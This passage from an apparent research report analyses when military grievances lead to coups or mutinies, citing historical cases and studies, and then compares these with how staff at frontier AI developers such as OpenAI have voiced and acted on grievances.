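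Sikkink and Walling also compared countries with and without trials, but mainly on human rights. They used a five-point scale of state violence, on which a lower score is better. In the 14 countries with at least two trial years, the average score improved by 0.6 points after trials began. In Brazil, which held no trials in the period, the score worsened by 0.9 points after the return to democracy. The only other country without trials was Guyana. Neither Brazil nor Guyana appears in their list of coups, but two countries are too few to show whether avoiding trials makes a coup more or less likely.

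A more serious difficulty is that governments choose when to hold trials. Uruguay's military forced the government to grant an amnesty in the 1980s, and major cases moved ahead only in 2006, when the armed forces had lost much of their influence. If governments prosecute only when they think it is safe, few coups will follow trials even if prosecuting a strong army would be very dangerous. So Sikkink and Walling have good evidence that the trials governments held seldom ended in a coup, but weaker evidence about what would have followed the trials that governments were too afraid to hold.

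General Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998 partly avoids this problem, because the Chilean government did not choose the timing. Sikkink and Walling recall that many Chileans were convinced the arrest would lead to a coup, and no coup followed. But Britain had arrested him at Spain's request, so aggrieved officers would not have freed him by overthrowing the Chilean government.

### Why autonomy is hard to measure

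Budget cuts can be measured in numbers, even if researchers disagree about which figure to use. Pion-Berlin rated autonomy only as low, medium or high, because many of his twelve areas couldn't be quantified. He also had to use a different test for each area. For force levels, he asked whether the military had grown or shrunk. A reduction would therefore count as a loss of autonomy even where officers agreed with it, as he says many career-minded officers did.

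Some ratings also depend on how hard the military fought back. On human rights, a military rates low if it has had to comply fully with civilian law, and medium if civilians at first prosecuted its officers but it later got court decisions overturned. Argentina rates medium. If the mutinies helped win the officers' immunity, they also raised the rating, and a researcher who used the ratings to explain the mutinies would be treating an effect of the mutinies as a cause.

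Researchers can also disagree about the same country. Pion-Berlin ranked Brazil's military as the most autonomous of his five countries, slightly above Chile's. Hunter, in *State and Soldier in Latin America*, a later report for the United States Institute of Peace, describes Brazil's military as having "intermediate autonomy" and Chile's as politically strong. Civilians had gained ground in Brazil by then, so both may have been right when they wrote. But they could also have counted different things, and without a common measure it is hard to tell.

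Even an agreed rating would measure how much autonomy an army has, not whether it recently lost any. An army that lost control of its senior appointments last month may be furious, but it would rate low just like an army that never had control and may be used to that. The ratings also cover only five countries over a few years, which is too little data to test whether losing autonomy makes coup attempts more likely. The claim therefore rests mostly on individual cases such as Brazil, which researchers tend to remember because a coup followed.

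Researchers could record what governments do instead of rating how much autonomy armies have. They could list, with dates, each time a government pardoned mutineers against their officers' wishes, moved soldiers' trials to civilian courts or imposed a new syllabus on the military academy, and then count how many of these acts were followed by a coup attempt within a year. Brazil in 1964 would add one such act and one coup, while Argentina would add several acts and, if Pion-Berlin is right about the mutineers, no coup attempts.

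## Does planned restructuring of the armed forces precede coup attempts?

Some coup attempts have come within days of a plan to restructure the armed forces. In Germany in 1920 the gap was thirteen days, and in Burkina Faso in 2015 it was two. Studies of many countries also find more attempts in the year after a government signs a peace agreement with rebels or creates a new security force. These results are clearer than those for yearly budget cuts. But governments often restructure their armies when they already have reason to fear a coup, so the restructuring may not have caused the attempts that followed.

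### Who loses, and how soon

Disbanding a single unit harms only its members, usually on a date they know in advance. The rest of the army may get the unit's money. Shrinking the officer corps harms the officers who have to leave, perhaps within months. Those who stay may face less competition for promotion, unless the government abolishes senior posts too.

Merging former enemies into the army threatens nearly everyone in it, but more slowly. Some soldiers lose their jobs to make room, and former rebels take posts that officers had expected to fill. Creating a rival force harms the army only later, if the new force receives money the army would have had or becomes strong enough to stop a coup.

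### The Ehrhardt brigade

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, which left no room for most of the volunteer units that had fought left-wing risings after the First World War. One of the strongest units, stationed just outside Berlin, was a naval brigade of roughly 5,000 men under Captain Hermann Ehrhardt. On 29 February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the brigade to disband.

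The next day General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, told the brigade at a parade that he would not accept the order. On 10 March he demanded that President Ebert withdraw it, but also that Ebert hold early elections, appoint new ministers and give him command of the army. Ebert and Noske refused, and Noske dismissed Lüttwitz on 11 March. The brigade marched on Berlin during the night of 12 March. By morning most of the government had fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, declared himself chancellor. A general strike and officials' refusal to cooperate ended the Kapp Putsch on 17 March.

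Lüttwitz objected to the order before he rebelled, so he did not invent the grievance afterwards to justify himself. But he and Kapp had been in contact with other plotters since 1919, and most of his demands on 10 March had nothing to do with the brigade. Without Noske's order, they might well have attempted a coup later in the year. Kapp's civilian allies were not ready in March, which suggests that the order and Lüttwitz's dismissal brought the coup forward.

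The brigade was also the force Lüttwitz needed to take Berlin, so even a plotter who didn't care about its members would have had to act before they handed in their weapons. The order therefore threatened both the soldiers' jobs and the plotters' chance of success, and we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

The treaty also threatened thousands of regular officers with dismissal, but most commanders neither joined the putsch nor fought for the government. Officers who hoped for a place in the smaller army could lose that chance by choosing the wrong side, whereas the brigade was about to be disbanded anyway.

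### Burkina Faso's presidential guard

President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso created a presidential guard in 1996. According to Africa Is a Country's *Self preservation in Ouagadougou* (2015), it had 1,200 to 1,300 men and also served as a secret police force. An uprising drove Compaoré from power in October 2014, and for most of the following year the transitional government avoided deciding what to do with the guard.

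When Prime Minister Isaac Zida, one of the guard's former commanders, planned to reduce its size and pay, the guard tried to force him to resign. This put the guard's own existence in question. The broadcaster VOA reported that the interference led to protests and prompted the authorities to order a review of the guard's role.

On 14 September 2015 the national reconciliation and reform commission gave Zida a report that called the guard "an army within an army" and proposed to break it up and redeploy its members. Two days later members of the guard launched a coup led by General Gilbert Diendéré, who had been Compaoré's right-hand man. The regional bloc ECOWAS, the regular army and public protests soon forced him to step down, and the transitional president returned to office on 23 September (Assanvo 2015, *Is Burkina Faso out of the woods?*). The plotters had declared themselves the country's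 rulers on 17 September, so they fell about a day short of the seven days in power that Powell and Thyne's list requires for a successful coup. The government disbanded the guard on 25 September (Los Angeles Times 2015, *Burkina Faso president disbands presidential guard*).

The guard was not about to lose its weapons in the week of the coup, although the two-day gap makes the report look like the trigger. The report was only a recommendation, not an order like the one Ehrhardt's men had received, and VOA reported before the coup that the government would probably not decide until October.

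The plotters also had other reasons to act in September. Peace Insight (2015) notes that the Constitutional Council had just ruled out candidates from several parties ahead of the October elections, and VOA later gave the exclusion of Compaoré's supporters as the guard's motive. Africa Confidential points to a new autopsy on Thomas Sankara, the president soldiers killed in 1987. The results were due on 19 September, and many people suspected Diendéré of commanding the killers. The International Crisis Group saw the coup as a joint action by guardsmen who feared for their future and members of the former ruling party who wanted revenge.

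The timing is evidence that the commission's report mattered, though weaker than it first appears. For a rough estimate, suppose the plotters were bound to act in the six weeks before the election and picked the day at random. The chance of their acting within two days of the report would be 2 in 42, or about 5 per cent. But if observers would have accepted any of four events in those weeks as the trigger, the chance of the plotters acting within two days of at least one of them would be up to 19 per cent.

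The guard had earlier used political pressure against a plan to cut its size and pay, and it staged a coup after a proposal to disband it. This is consistent with soldiers taking more risks when they are about to lose the power to resist. But by September the election was also closer and the guard's political allies could no longer stand in it, so the threat to the guard was not the only thing that had changed.

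Other soldiers had little reason to help. Fox News reported that the guard's large budget had long caused resentment in the rest of the armed forces, and the regular army pressed Diendéré to give up. After the coup failed, prosecutors charged him with murder and attacking state security. Ordinary guardsmen were treated more leniently. Amnesty International (2015) found that gunfire by the guard had killed 14 unarmed protesters and bystanders, but reported in October that the army was taking guardsmen back. The commission had proposed much the same before the coup. In the payoff rule, C was therefore close to S for many of them, and even a coup with a small chance of success can then be worth attempting. However, they could not have counted on such lenient treatment.

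### Which Spanish officers rebelled in 1936?

In Germany and Burkina Faso, everyone in the threatened unit faced much the same loss, so we can't compare members who lost with members who didn't. We can make that comparison in Spain's Second Republic because its reforms helped some officers and harmed others.

The Republic inherited about 21,000 officers in 1931. By 1932, when its reductions had their greatest effect, 12,968 remained on the active list, according to Alpert in *The Republican Army in the Spanish Civil War, 1936–1939*. Manuel Azaña, the war minister, achieved most of this reduction of nearly 40 per cent by letting officers retire on full pay, which gave those who left less to complain about. He also gave the air force more independence, cancelled some promotions made under Primo de Rivera's dictatorship, and abolished the rank of lieutenant general, which reduced vacancies at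 the top.

In July 1936 part of the Spanish army rebelled against a left-wing government and started the civil war. La Parra‐Pérez (2019), in *For a fistful of pesetas?*, studied which officers joined the rebels by following their careers from 1931 to 1936 through the military yearbooks and matching them with a record of the side each one took. The data cover almost 12,000 officers in the corps most directly involved in combat, according to his summary, *The Political Economy of the Army in a Nonconsolidated Democracy* (2019).

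His main results cover areas that stayed under the Republic's control. Aviators there were almost 20 percentage points less likely to rebel than otherwise similar artillerymen. Officers were more likely to rebel if their prospects had worsened when Azaña abolished the rank of lieutenant general, and less likely if they had advanced faster in the months before the war.

The evidence on the cancelled promotions is weaker. Officers whose promotions were cancelled were more likely to rebel, but a difference at least this large would appear about 9 per cent of the time if cancellation had no effect (p = 0.089). Promotions before 1935 were not significantly related to the side an officer chose. La Parra-Pérez concludes that officers gave much less weight to older changes in their rank or position.

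This may explain why the abolition of a rank still mattered years later. An officer could get used to a setback in 1932, but the missing rank continued to limit his career prospects. A completed reform can therefore keep causing resentment if it permanently lowers officers' prospects.

Career interests only partly explain who rebelled. Officers were more likely to rebel if their unit's leader did, and less likely to rebel where the left had done well in the February election. Members of the Assault Guard, which required proven loyalty to the Republic, tended to remain loyal. Aviators may also have differed from artillerymen in ways the yearbooks didn't record, such as their politics before they joined the air force.

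The study also measures which side officers took once a rising had begun, so we can't use it to determine whether Azaña's reforms caused anyone to start one. As with the sailors' amnesty in Brazil, the reforms may instead have affected how many officers were willing to join the conspirators.

### Merging former enemies into the army

A government that ends a civil war by negotiation often agrees to take rebels into the army. White (2020), in *The Perils of Peace*, argues that this threatens the military because the army may be dissolved and rebuilt, and because soldiers have to serve beside people they recently fought. Using global data, he found that coups were much more likely in countries that had recently signed a peace agreement, especially if the agreement provided for military integration.

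De Bruin's *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* cites White's work as showing that coup risk doubles in the year after a peace agreement is signed. The average is roughly one attempt per twenty country-years, so doubling it would mean about one attempt for every ten agreements in their first year. The true figure is probably higher, because countries leaving a civil war are likely to start with above-average risk, but most agreements would still get through the year without a coup attempt.

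Burundi is the clearest case of the reaction White describes. An agreement signed in August 2000 provided for Hutus to join a largely Tutsi army, and soldiers attempted two coups in 2001. Tutsi officers accepted Hutus in the lower ranks but resisted letting them become officers. One officer feared that integration would mean demobilising Tutsi soldiers and "throwing them out into the street".

In other countries, former rebels staged the coup rather than the aggrieved army. Guinea-Bissau's government signed an agreement with rebels in November 1998 that gave them half the ministries. President Vieira then delayed parts of it, including the disarmament of his presidential guard, and former rebels overthrew him the following May. They were angry that a reform had stalled, and they had positions inside the state from which to organise a coup. *Power Sharing and Coups d'état in Postconflict Settings*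 (De Bruin, 2024) distinguishes between these two routes. Power-sharing gives existing elites a motive to protect their status, and it gives former rebels the access and resources to seize power. A count of coups after peace agreements combines the two, so we can't attribute all of the increase White found to grievances in the old army.

The terms of an agreement also depend on how the war went. Governments have more reason to accept rebels into the army when the rebels are strong, which usually means the army has failed to defeat them. Its officers may blame the government for that failure and might have attempted a coup even if the agreement had not changed the army.

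Armies can also resist integration without a coup. After Nepal's 2006 peace agreement, the army chief publicly refused to take in Maoist rebels. When that didn't work, the army recruited more non-Maoist soldiers to offset them.

### Creating a rival force

Rulers who distrust the army often build armed organisations that report to them through a separate chain of command, a strategy called counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, tested it using sixteen case studies and data on security forces in many countries. She found that coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed but no less common. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

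Coups fail more often against such rulers mainly because some of the armed men resist. Separate forces could also make it harder for plotters to coordinate, but De Bruin found less evidence of this in her cases. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her later book, explains that members of a presidential guard or militia have reason to fight because new rulers may disband them. In Burkina Faso the same fear led the guard to attempt a coup instead of resisting one. The guard had depended on Compaoré, and once he was gone, the threat to disband it came from the government it was supposed to protect. A ruler who creates a separate force to protect himself may therefore leave his successors with a unit that is dangerous to dissolve.

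The increase in attempts fits the idea that the regular army resents a rival. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin says counterbalancing can provoke coup attempts by causing anger within the armed forces. But she acknowledges in her book that she can't rule out another explanation, which is that leaders create new forces because they already face a high risk of a coup.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2025), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2025, makes this alternative more plausible. Kyzym argues that dictators counterbalance more after surviving a coup attempt. He tested this with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compared the change in counterbalancing in countries that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that didn't. Failed coups led to a statistically significant but moderate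 increase.

Suppose officers in a divided army attempt a coup in March and fail, the ruler creates a militia in June, and other officers try again the next spring. The militia would appear to have provoked the second attempt even if the army's divisions caused both. But Kyzym's result could also mean De Bruin's figures understate the danger. He suggests that dictators choose a favorable time to create such forces, and a failed coup may leave the army too weak or frightened to object. As with human rights trials, the recorded cases may then be mostly the safer ones.

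The type of force may matter. De Bruin compared four countries. In Ghana, Nkrumah built up a presidential guard, and in Mali, the government created a militia. The army overthrew the government in both countries. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police, and their governments survived. In the wider data, more coup attempts followed the creation of militias and intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The result for guards fits poorly with Ghana, but dividing the data by type leaves fewer cases of each, so a real effect is easier to miss.

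Some invented numbers show why a ruler might accept the extra risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an attempt is 5 per cent and half of all attempts succeed, so the chance of losing power is 2.5 per cent. A new militia raises the chance of an attempt to 8 per cent for one year and eventually lowers the success rate to 30 per cent. If the militia can fight from the start, the ruler's risk is almost unchanged in the first year, at 2.4 per cent, and then falls to 1.5 per cent as the chance of an attempt returns to 5 per cent. If the militia needs a year of training first, the risk in that year rises to 4 per cent, the highest in this example, because the army already resents the militia but the militia cannot yet help to defeat a coup.

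### Is the danger greatest before a reform is complete?

The German and Burkinabè coups both took place after a plan became known and before anyone carried it out, and De Bruin places Burundi's attempts during the agreement's implementation. This timing fits the argument that soldiers have most reason to act while they still can. But historians are more likely to connect a coup with a reform when the two happen close together, so the cases they identify will tend to have short gaps between them.

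The larger studies can't settle the question because they don't separate the announcement of a reform from its completion. White measured what happened after governments signed agreements, and De Bruin measured what happened in the year after they created a new force. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, research on military integration and the return of civil war has a similar problem, because studies have generally recorded whether a settlement required integration, not whether the parties carried it out, which they often fail to do.

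To test the idea, researchers would need the dates on which each plan became known, became official and took full effect, so that they could compare the number of coup attempts per month in each period. A simple count of attempts would be misleading because some reforms take much longer than others. With a constant risk of 5 per cent a year, about 14 per cent of three-year reforms would see an attempt before they were finished, compared with about 0.2 per cent of two-week reforms, even if the reforms had no effect on the risk.

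Comparing planned reforms with completed ones would still be difficult. A successful coup can stop a reform, and a credible threat can make the government drop it, so most completed reforms will be ones that the army accepted or was too weak to prevent. Burkina Faso's government disbanded the presidential guard only after the guard's coup had failed. If many completed reforms followed failed coups, a low rate of coup attempts afterwards could reflect the weakness of the soldiers who lost.

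## Why do most aggrieved armies not attempt a coup?

In 1999, soldiers in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire protested over money they were owed for peacekeeping in the Central African Republic. The Senegalese soldiers set up a roadblock in April, and no coup followed. In Côte d'Ivoire, about 50 soldiers protested in Abidjan on 23 December, and after negotiations failed, the protest turned into a coup against President Henri Konan Bédié. *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, 2022) records both cases. A historian of coups would have had reason to study only the one in Côte d'Ivoire.

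Most corporate grievances end as Senegal's did, or more quietly. Coup attempts are so rare that even a grievance that makes one much more likely usually doesn't lead to one. Officers who want a coup also have to believe others will join it. Soldiers who only want their money can often get some of it by mutinying, which is less dangerous.

### How many grievances lead to nothing?

Histories that start from coups leave out grievances that led to no attempt, which may be the great majority. Suppose that 1,000 country-years include 30 coup attempts and 300 years in which the government cut the military budget, and that a cut doubles the risk of an attempt. The risk is then about 2.3 per cent in a year without a cut and 4.6 per cent in a year with one, so about 14 of the 30 attempts follow cuts. A historian who studies only the attempts will find that nearly half followed a cut, but about 286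 of the 300 cuts, or 95 per cent, led to no attempt. Half of the 14 attempts that followed cuts would have happened anyway, so the cuts caused about seven attempts, or one for every 43 cuts.

Most cuts would not lead to a coup attempt even if their effect were stronger. If cuts multiplied the risk by five, about 20 of the 30 attempts would follow cuts, but 93 per cent of cuts would still not be followed by an attempt. If all 30 attempts followed cuts, the figure would still be 90 per cent, because there are ten times as many cuts as attempts.

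The real rate of attempts is somewhat higher than in this example. In *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster used Powell and Thyne's list and counted at least one attempt in 381 of 7,909 country-years between 1950 and 2004, or 4.8 per cent. If cuts took place in 30 per cent of those country-years and doubled the risk, about 93 per cent of the country-years with cuts would have passed without an attempt.

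The 30 per cent figure is invented, and we can't work out the true figure from average changes in spending. In Böhmelt and colleagues' data, military spending rose by 48 per cent in the average year, but 29 of those 48 points come from a single entry in which it rose almost 2,000-fold. Other grievances are probably more common than cuts. If some officers in every army resent their pay every year, a coup attempt follows that resentment only 4.8 per cent of the time, however much it contributes to the attempts that occur.

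A Philippine case illustrates the problem with reasoning backwards from military interventions to their causes. On 27 July 2003, more than 300 officers and men occupied the Oakwood hotel in Makati and accused the government of corruption, selling arms to its enemies and sponsoring terrorism. Antonio Trillanes, a navy lieutenant who had helped to lead them, then wrote *Preventing Military Interventions* (2004), in which he looked for common causes in nine interventions by Philippine soldiers since 1970. He found six causes within the armed forces, including low pay, political patronage in promotions and a lack of supplies for troops in the field, and six outside them, including widespread poverty and electoral fraud.

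Trillanes reasoned that soldiers would stop intervening if the government removed these causes. He may have been right, but he had examined only the interventions. Low pay and poverty presumably also persisted through the many years when soldiers did not intervene. Because he took part in the occupation, he also had reason to present it as a response to real wrongs.

A search for coups would miss Brazil after military rule ended in 1985. Hunter's account suggests that civilians gained influence at the military's expense, but the officers did not attempt a coup. Argentina's officers, who lost much more, mutinied but left the president in office.

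### Why officers wait for one another

An army can be full of angry officers and still produce no conspiracy, because each officer has to guess what the others will do. According to Naunihal Singh, quoted by Böhmelt and colleagues, what matters most to an officer during a coup is supporting the side he believes everybody else will support. This is why plotters try to persuade the rest of the army that they will win.

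Suppose ten commanders control the troops around the capital. All ten would welcome a coup, but each will join only if he expects at least five others to. If each expects nobody else to join, nobody does, and their expectations are correct. The same commanders, with the same grievance, would all join if each expected the others to.

Some grievances may help officers coordinate. When President Goulart pardoned Brazil's mutinous sailors in 1964, every officer heard about it and could assume that his colleagues were angry too. An officer who privately resents his pay cannot be sure that his colleagues do too. A public insult to the army may therefore be more likely to lead to a coup than a private hardship that harms officers more.

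Officers take a risk when they sound out their colleagues. Böhmelt and colleagues cite the strategist Edward Luttwak, who thought that an officer would naturally report anyone who invited him to join a coup. If plotters approach 20 officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting them, they have a 36 per cent chance of keeping their secret. If they know all 20 well, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting them, their chance rises to 82 per cent.

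Officers often form such friendships as cadets. The core group behind Thailand's 1981 coup attempt came from one class at the military academy, and another class led the 1991 coup. Böhmelt and colleagues tested whether countries with a military academy have more coup attempts, accounting for factors such as economic growth, political instability and military spending. They found that an academy raised the yearly risk by between 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model, which is a large effect given an average risk of 4.8 per cent.

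The timing also suggests that academies matter. Officers typically need at least 15 years after graduation to rise to battalion command, so an academy should have its full effect only after a long delay. Having an academy the year before roughly doubled the odds of a coup attempt, while having one 19 years before multiplied them by about 3.6.

But Böhmelt and colleagues acknowledge that countries with strong militaries are more likely to have academies, and they could adjust only for the differences between countries that they measured. Academies may also give officers shared political beliefs and a stronger sense of the army's interests, which would add to their grievances as well as their ability to act on them. The study can't separate these effects.

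Böhmelt and colleagues conclude that academies raise the risk mainly outside democracies, but their evidence for that difference is weak. The estimated effect was larger in democracies than in other countries, though not statistically significant, probably because the democracies in that model had only 32 attempts. The data are consistent with academies being harmless in democracies, but also with academies being as risky there as elsewhere.

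### Mutiny as a cheaper option

Soldiers who have a complaint but don't want to run the country can mutiny. *What Global Mutiny Trends Can Teach Us About Russia After Prigozhin’s Uprising* (Dwyer, 2023) describes mutiny as a way of negotiating, a view based partly on more than 100 interviews with former mutineers in Africa. Unlike coup plotters, who need secrecy, mutineers seek attention by blocking main roads and talking to the media. Many have already warned their commanders. They also insist that they don't want to overthrow the government, partly to protect themselves, because governments have often punished coup leaders much more harshly than mutineers.

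The payoff rule used earlier can also include mutiny. After the budget cut in the first example, the officers had 60, a successful coup was worth 150 to them and a failed one −50, so they needed a 0.55 chance of success to attempt a coup. Suppose a mutiny has a 0.6 chance of restoring the 100 they had before, and leaves them with 40 if it fails. It is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, so a coup is better only if its chance of success is above 0.63. Officers whose coup has a 0.6 chance of success would attempt it if they had no alternative, but they do better to mutiny.

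However, officers seldom lead mutinies. *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025) reports that ordinary soldiers organised most mutinies since 1945, whereas senior officers lead most coups. Officers with a complaint can petition or threaten to resign, as the Portuguese captains did. They can also encourage their men to mutiny, which puts pressure on the government without exposing the officers.

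Escribà-Folch and colleagues report 474 mutinies and 474 coup attempts worldwide between 1946 and 2018. They found that mutinies were more likely after a government began recruiting foreigners into the army, which local soldiers may see as a threat to their pay and promotion. Earlier work by two of them suggests that foreign recruits also make it harder for officers to stage a coup. If both findings are right, recruiting foreigners gives soldiers a grievance but lowers the chance that a coup would succeed, so we should expect mutinies rather than coups.

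In some places mutinies may have replaced coups. De Bruin (2021), in *Review Essay 60*, discusses a study by Dwyer and Oisín Tansey, which found that coup attempts in West and Central Africa fell from 69 between 1960 and 1989 to 46 between 1990 and 2019, while mutinies rose from 14 to 65. Dwyer and Tansey argue that foreign governments became more willing to punish regimes that took power by coup, and that senior officers found they could keep their privileges under elected governments. In the payoff rule, the first change lowered B and the second raised S. Neither change gave ordinary soldiers much reason to stop mutinying, and democratic talk of accountability may have encouraged them to make demands.

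De Bruin finds most of this convincing but notes that Dwyer and Tansey don't show whether soldiers have more grievances than before or just more opportunities to express them. They also don't consider the effect of peace agreements, although several of Côte d'Ivoire's mutinies were about the terms for demobilising soldiers or taking rebels into the army. It is also unclear whether the soldiers who mutinied after 1990 would have attempted coups earlier. Many of them probably would not have, since mutinies and coups are usually led by different ranks.

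### Are mutinies an early warning of coups?

Schiel and colleagues counted 159 mutinies in Africa between 1950 and 2018. Eight of them, or 5 per cent, escalated into coup attempts. In Mali in 2012, for example, a local mutiny turned into a coup when Captain Amadou Sanogo and his supporters left their barracks for the capital and removed the government.

The true share may be lower than 5 per cent, because journalists are more likely to miss a small mutiny than one that becomes a coup. Schiel and colleagues found 35 mutinies missing from Dwyer's earlier count of 71 for West and Central Africa, and they think both searches may have missed more. Some of the eight may also have been coups from the start. In Sierra Leone in 1992, ordinary soldiers told Dwyer that they had set out for the capital intending only to mutiny, while officers told her that the mutiny was a ruse to get the men to come.

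Even so, a risk of 5 per cent is high for such a short period. At the worldwide rate of 4.8 per cent a year, the chance of a coup attempt in a given week is about 0.1 per cent. If mutinies that escalate usually do so within a week, the risk during a mutiny is roughly 50 times the normal level. The comparison is rough, and coup attempts are more common in Africa than elsewhere, but even if the African rate were double the world's, the risk during a mutiny would still be more than 20 times the normal level.

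The evidence on later coups is less clear. Schiel and colleagues found that the risk of a coup attempt fell by about half between the first and tenth years after a mutiny. When they also controlled for the time since the last coup attempt, the link with mutinies was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Perhaps troubled armies are prone to both, and a recent mutiny adds little to a prediction that already accounts for earlier coup attempts. The Broker, a magazine on international development, reports that mutinies also did not predict coups in Dwyer's own data, which cover 52 years in West and Central Africa.

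Mutinies and coup attempts also don't always happen in the same places. Schiel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the number of mutinies and the number of coup attempts across African countries, where 1 would mean the countries ranked in the same order on both. Cameroon had mutinies in 2015 and 2017 despite having little history of coups.

### Do concessions calm soldiers or reward threats?

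Governments often pay mutineers. In January 2017 soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire seized the country's second-largest city, Bouaké, and demanded bonuses, higher pay and better living conditions. The government eventually promised about 8,500 of them $19,000 each, in a country with an annual output per person of about $1,400. In February special forces mutinied because the deal had left them out. Later that year thousands of soldiers protested in the streets after a spokesman said they would give up the money the government still owed them. In December the original mutineers rebelled again over unpaid bonuses.

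In the February mutiny, one group saw another get paid and copied it, which suggests that concessions encourage more threats. The later protests seem to have had a different cause, since those soldiers were demanding money the government had already promised. The government might have avoided these protests by paying in full at once, but that would also have shown every other unit how much a mutiny could earn.

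Dwyer finds that mutineers often win quick concessions, but these rarely lead to lasting changes in the armed forces, so further mutinies are common. Soldiers may mutiny again because the first mutiny worked, or because the government made concessions without dealing with their complaint.

Concessions to mutineers may still make coups less attractive. In the example above, suppose the first payout convinces soldiers that a mutiny has a 0.8 chance of success instead of 0.6. A mutiny is then worth 88 to them instead of 76, and a coup is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 0.69. The payout therefore encourages mutinies but discourages coups, at least among soldiers who choose between the two in advance. But with more mutinies, there are more chances that one could turn into a coup, as Mali's did.

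Governments can punish mutineers instead of making concessions, but punishment creates new grievances. In *Confronting Rebellion in Weak States*, Codjo (2020) compared how two governments in Benin dealt with a 1992 military revolt. He cites official records including a November 1992 decree that stripped some officers of their rank, a 1998 amnesty law, and a 1999 decree that restored the careers of soldiers covered by the amnesty. Codjo concludes that a lasting settlement depended on the president's leadership style and on politicians already agreeing on the rules of government. If so, the same concession could work in one country and fail in another.

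Governments also raise pay before anyone rebels. Böhmelt and colleagues found fewer coup attempts in countries that spent more per soldier, but no significant effect from yearly changes in spending. Perhaps soldiers give a government more credit for good conditions they expect to last than for a single rise. But spending per soldier did poorly in the stricter tests by Gassebner and colleagues, so their finding is weak evidence that paying soldiers well prevents coups. A government may also be paying more because its officers have already threatened it, as Collier and Hoeffler's account of extortion suggests.

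In December 2025 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., announced that he would raise the base pay of military and other uniformed personnel in stages from 2026 to 2028, along with their subsistence allowances. Stratfor's *Philippines* (2025) reported that the announcement came amid coup rumours and a growing corruption scandal. The timing doesn't establish that he raised pay because of the rumours.

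Spreading the pay rise over three years gives soldiers something to lose if they rebel in the meantime, provided they trust the government to pay the later instalments. But the rise addresses only some of the complaints on Trillanes's list, which included government corruption as well as low pay. Officers who care mainly about corruption might regard the money as a bribe. About 19 in 20 country-years pass without a coup attempt, so a year or two without one would be little evidence that the rise worked, though Marcos's supporters may credit it.

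## What grievances have AI staff voiced, and how have they acted on them?

Staff at frontier AI developers have objected to changes in who controls their employer, to what they see as neglect of safety, and to military use of their work. They have signed letters, resigned, threatened to resign together and filed briefs in lawsuits. There is no publicly documented case of staff seizing a model or a company's computing systems. Staff have sometimes got what they wanted, usually when executives, officials or investors wanted it too.

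Like lists of coups, the public record leaves out quiet disputes. If a researcher complains to her manager and gets her way, the press doesn't report it.

### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to make advanced AI benefit humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and three senior researchers quit the same day.

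Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

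The board had the legal power to make the dismissal, though some commentators called it a coup. The staff's response resembled that of the Portuguese captains who agreed in October 1973 to resign together. It was also unusually safe. Because of Microsoft's offer, staff who carried out the threat would still have had jobs, so C was close to S in the payoff rule. As the number of signatures grew, each employee could also see that others would leave, which officers sounding out their colleagues can rarely do.

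The staff's motives are as hard to separate as those of officers who defend their army's budget. The staff accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, but many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. That deal would probably have fallen through if OpenAI had lost its chief executive and most of its researchers.

Altman and other executives did the bargaining, and the staff's threat strengthened their position. The largest staff action at a frontier developer, as a share of the workforce, therefore supported management against the board that was supposed to oversee it. The dispute was also not clearly about safety. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review that a law firm did for the company attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development.

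### OpenAI's change of corporate form

Some AI staff complain of mission drift, meaning that their company has moved away from the purpose for which they say they joined. The clearest case concerns OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control.

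In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, to stop the conversion. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit them. Later that month, about ten former employees joined academics and campaigners in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene.

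On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 it completed a revised restructuring that gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the new company and the power to appoint its directors.

The former employees got much of what they had asked for, but their pressure may not have been the reason. OpenAI said it had decided after talks with the two attorneys general, who had legal powers over the conversion that former staff lacked. Musk and many others were also pressing the company.

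Current employees did not organise a comparable public protest. Some may have agreed with the plan, and those who didn't had reasons to keep quiet. They could lose their jobs, and the value of their shares depended partly on investors who wanted the restructuring.

### The departures of 2024

People have left OpenAI over its direction since at least 2020, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues resigned. They founded Anthropic the following year. The departures became more public in 2024.

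In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

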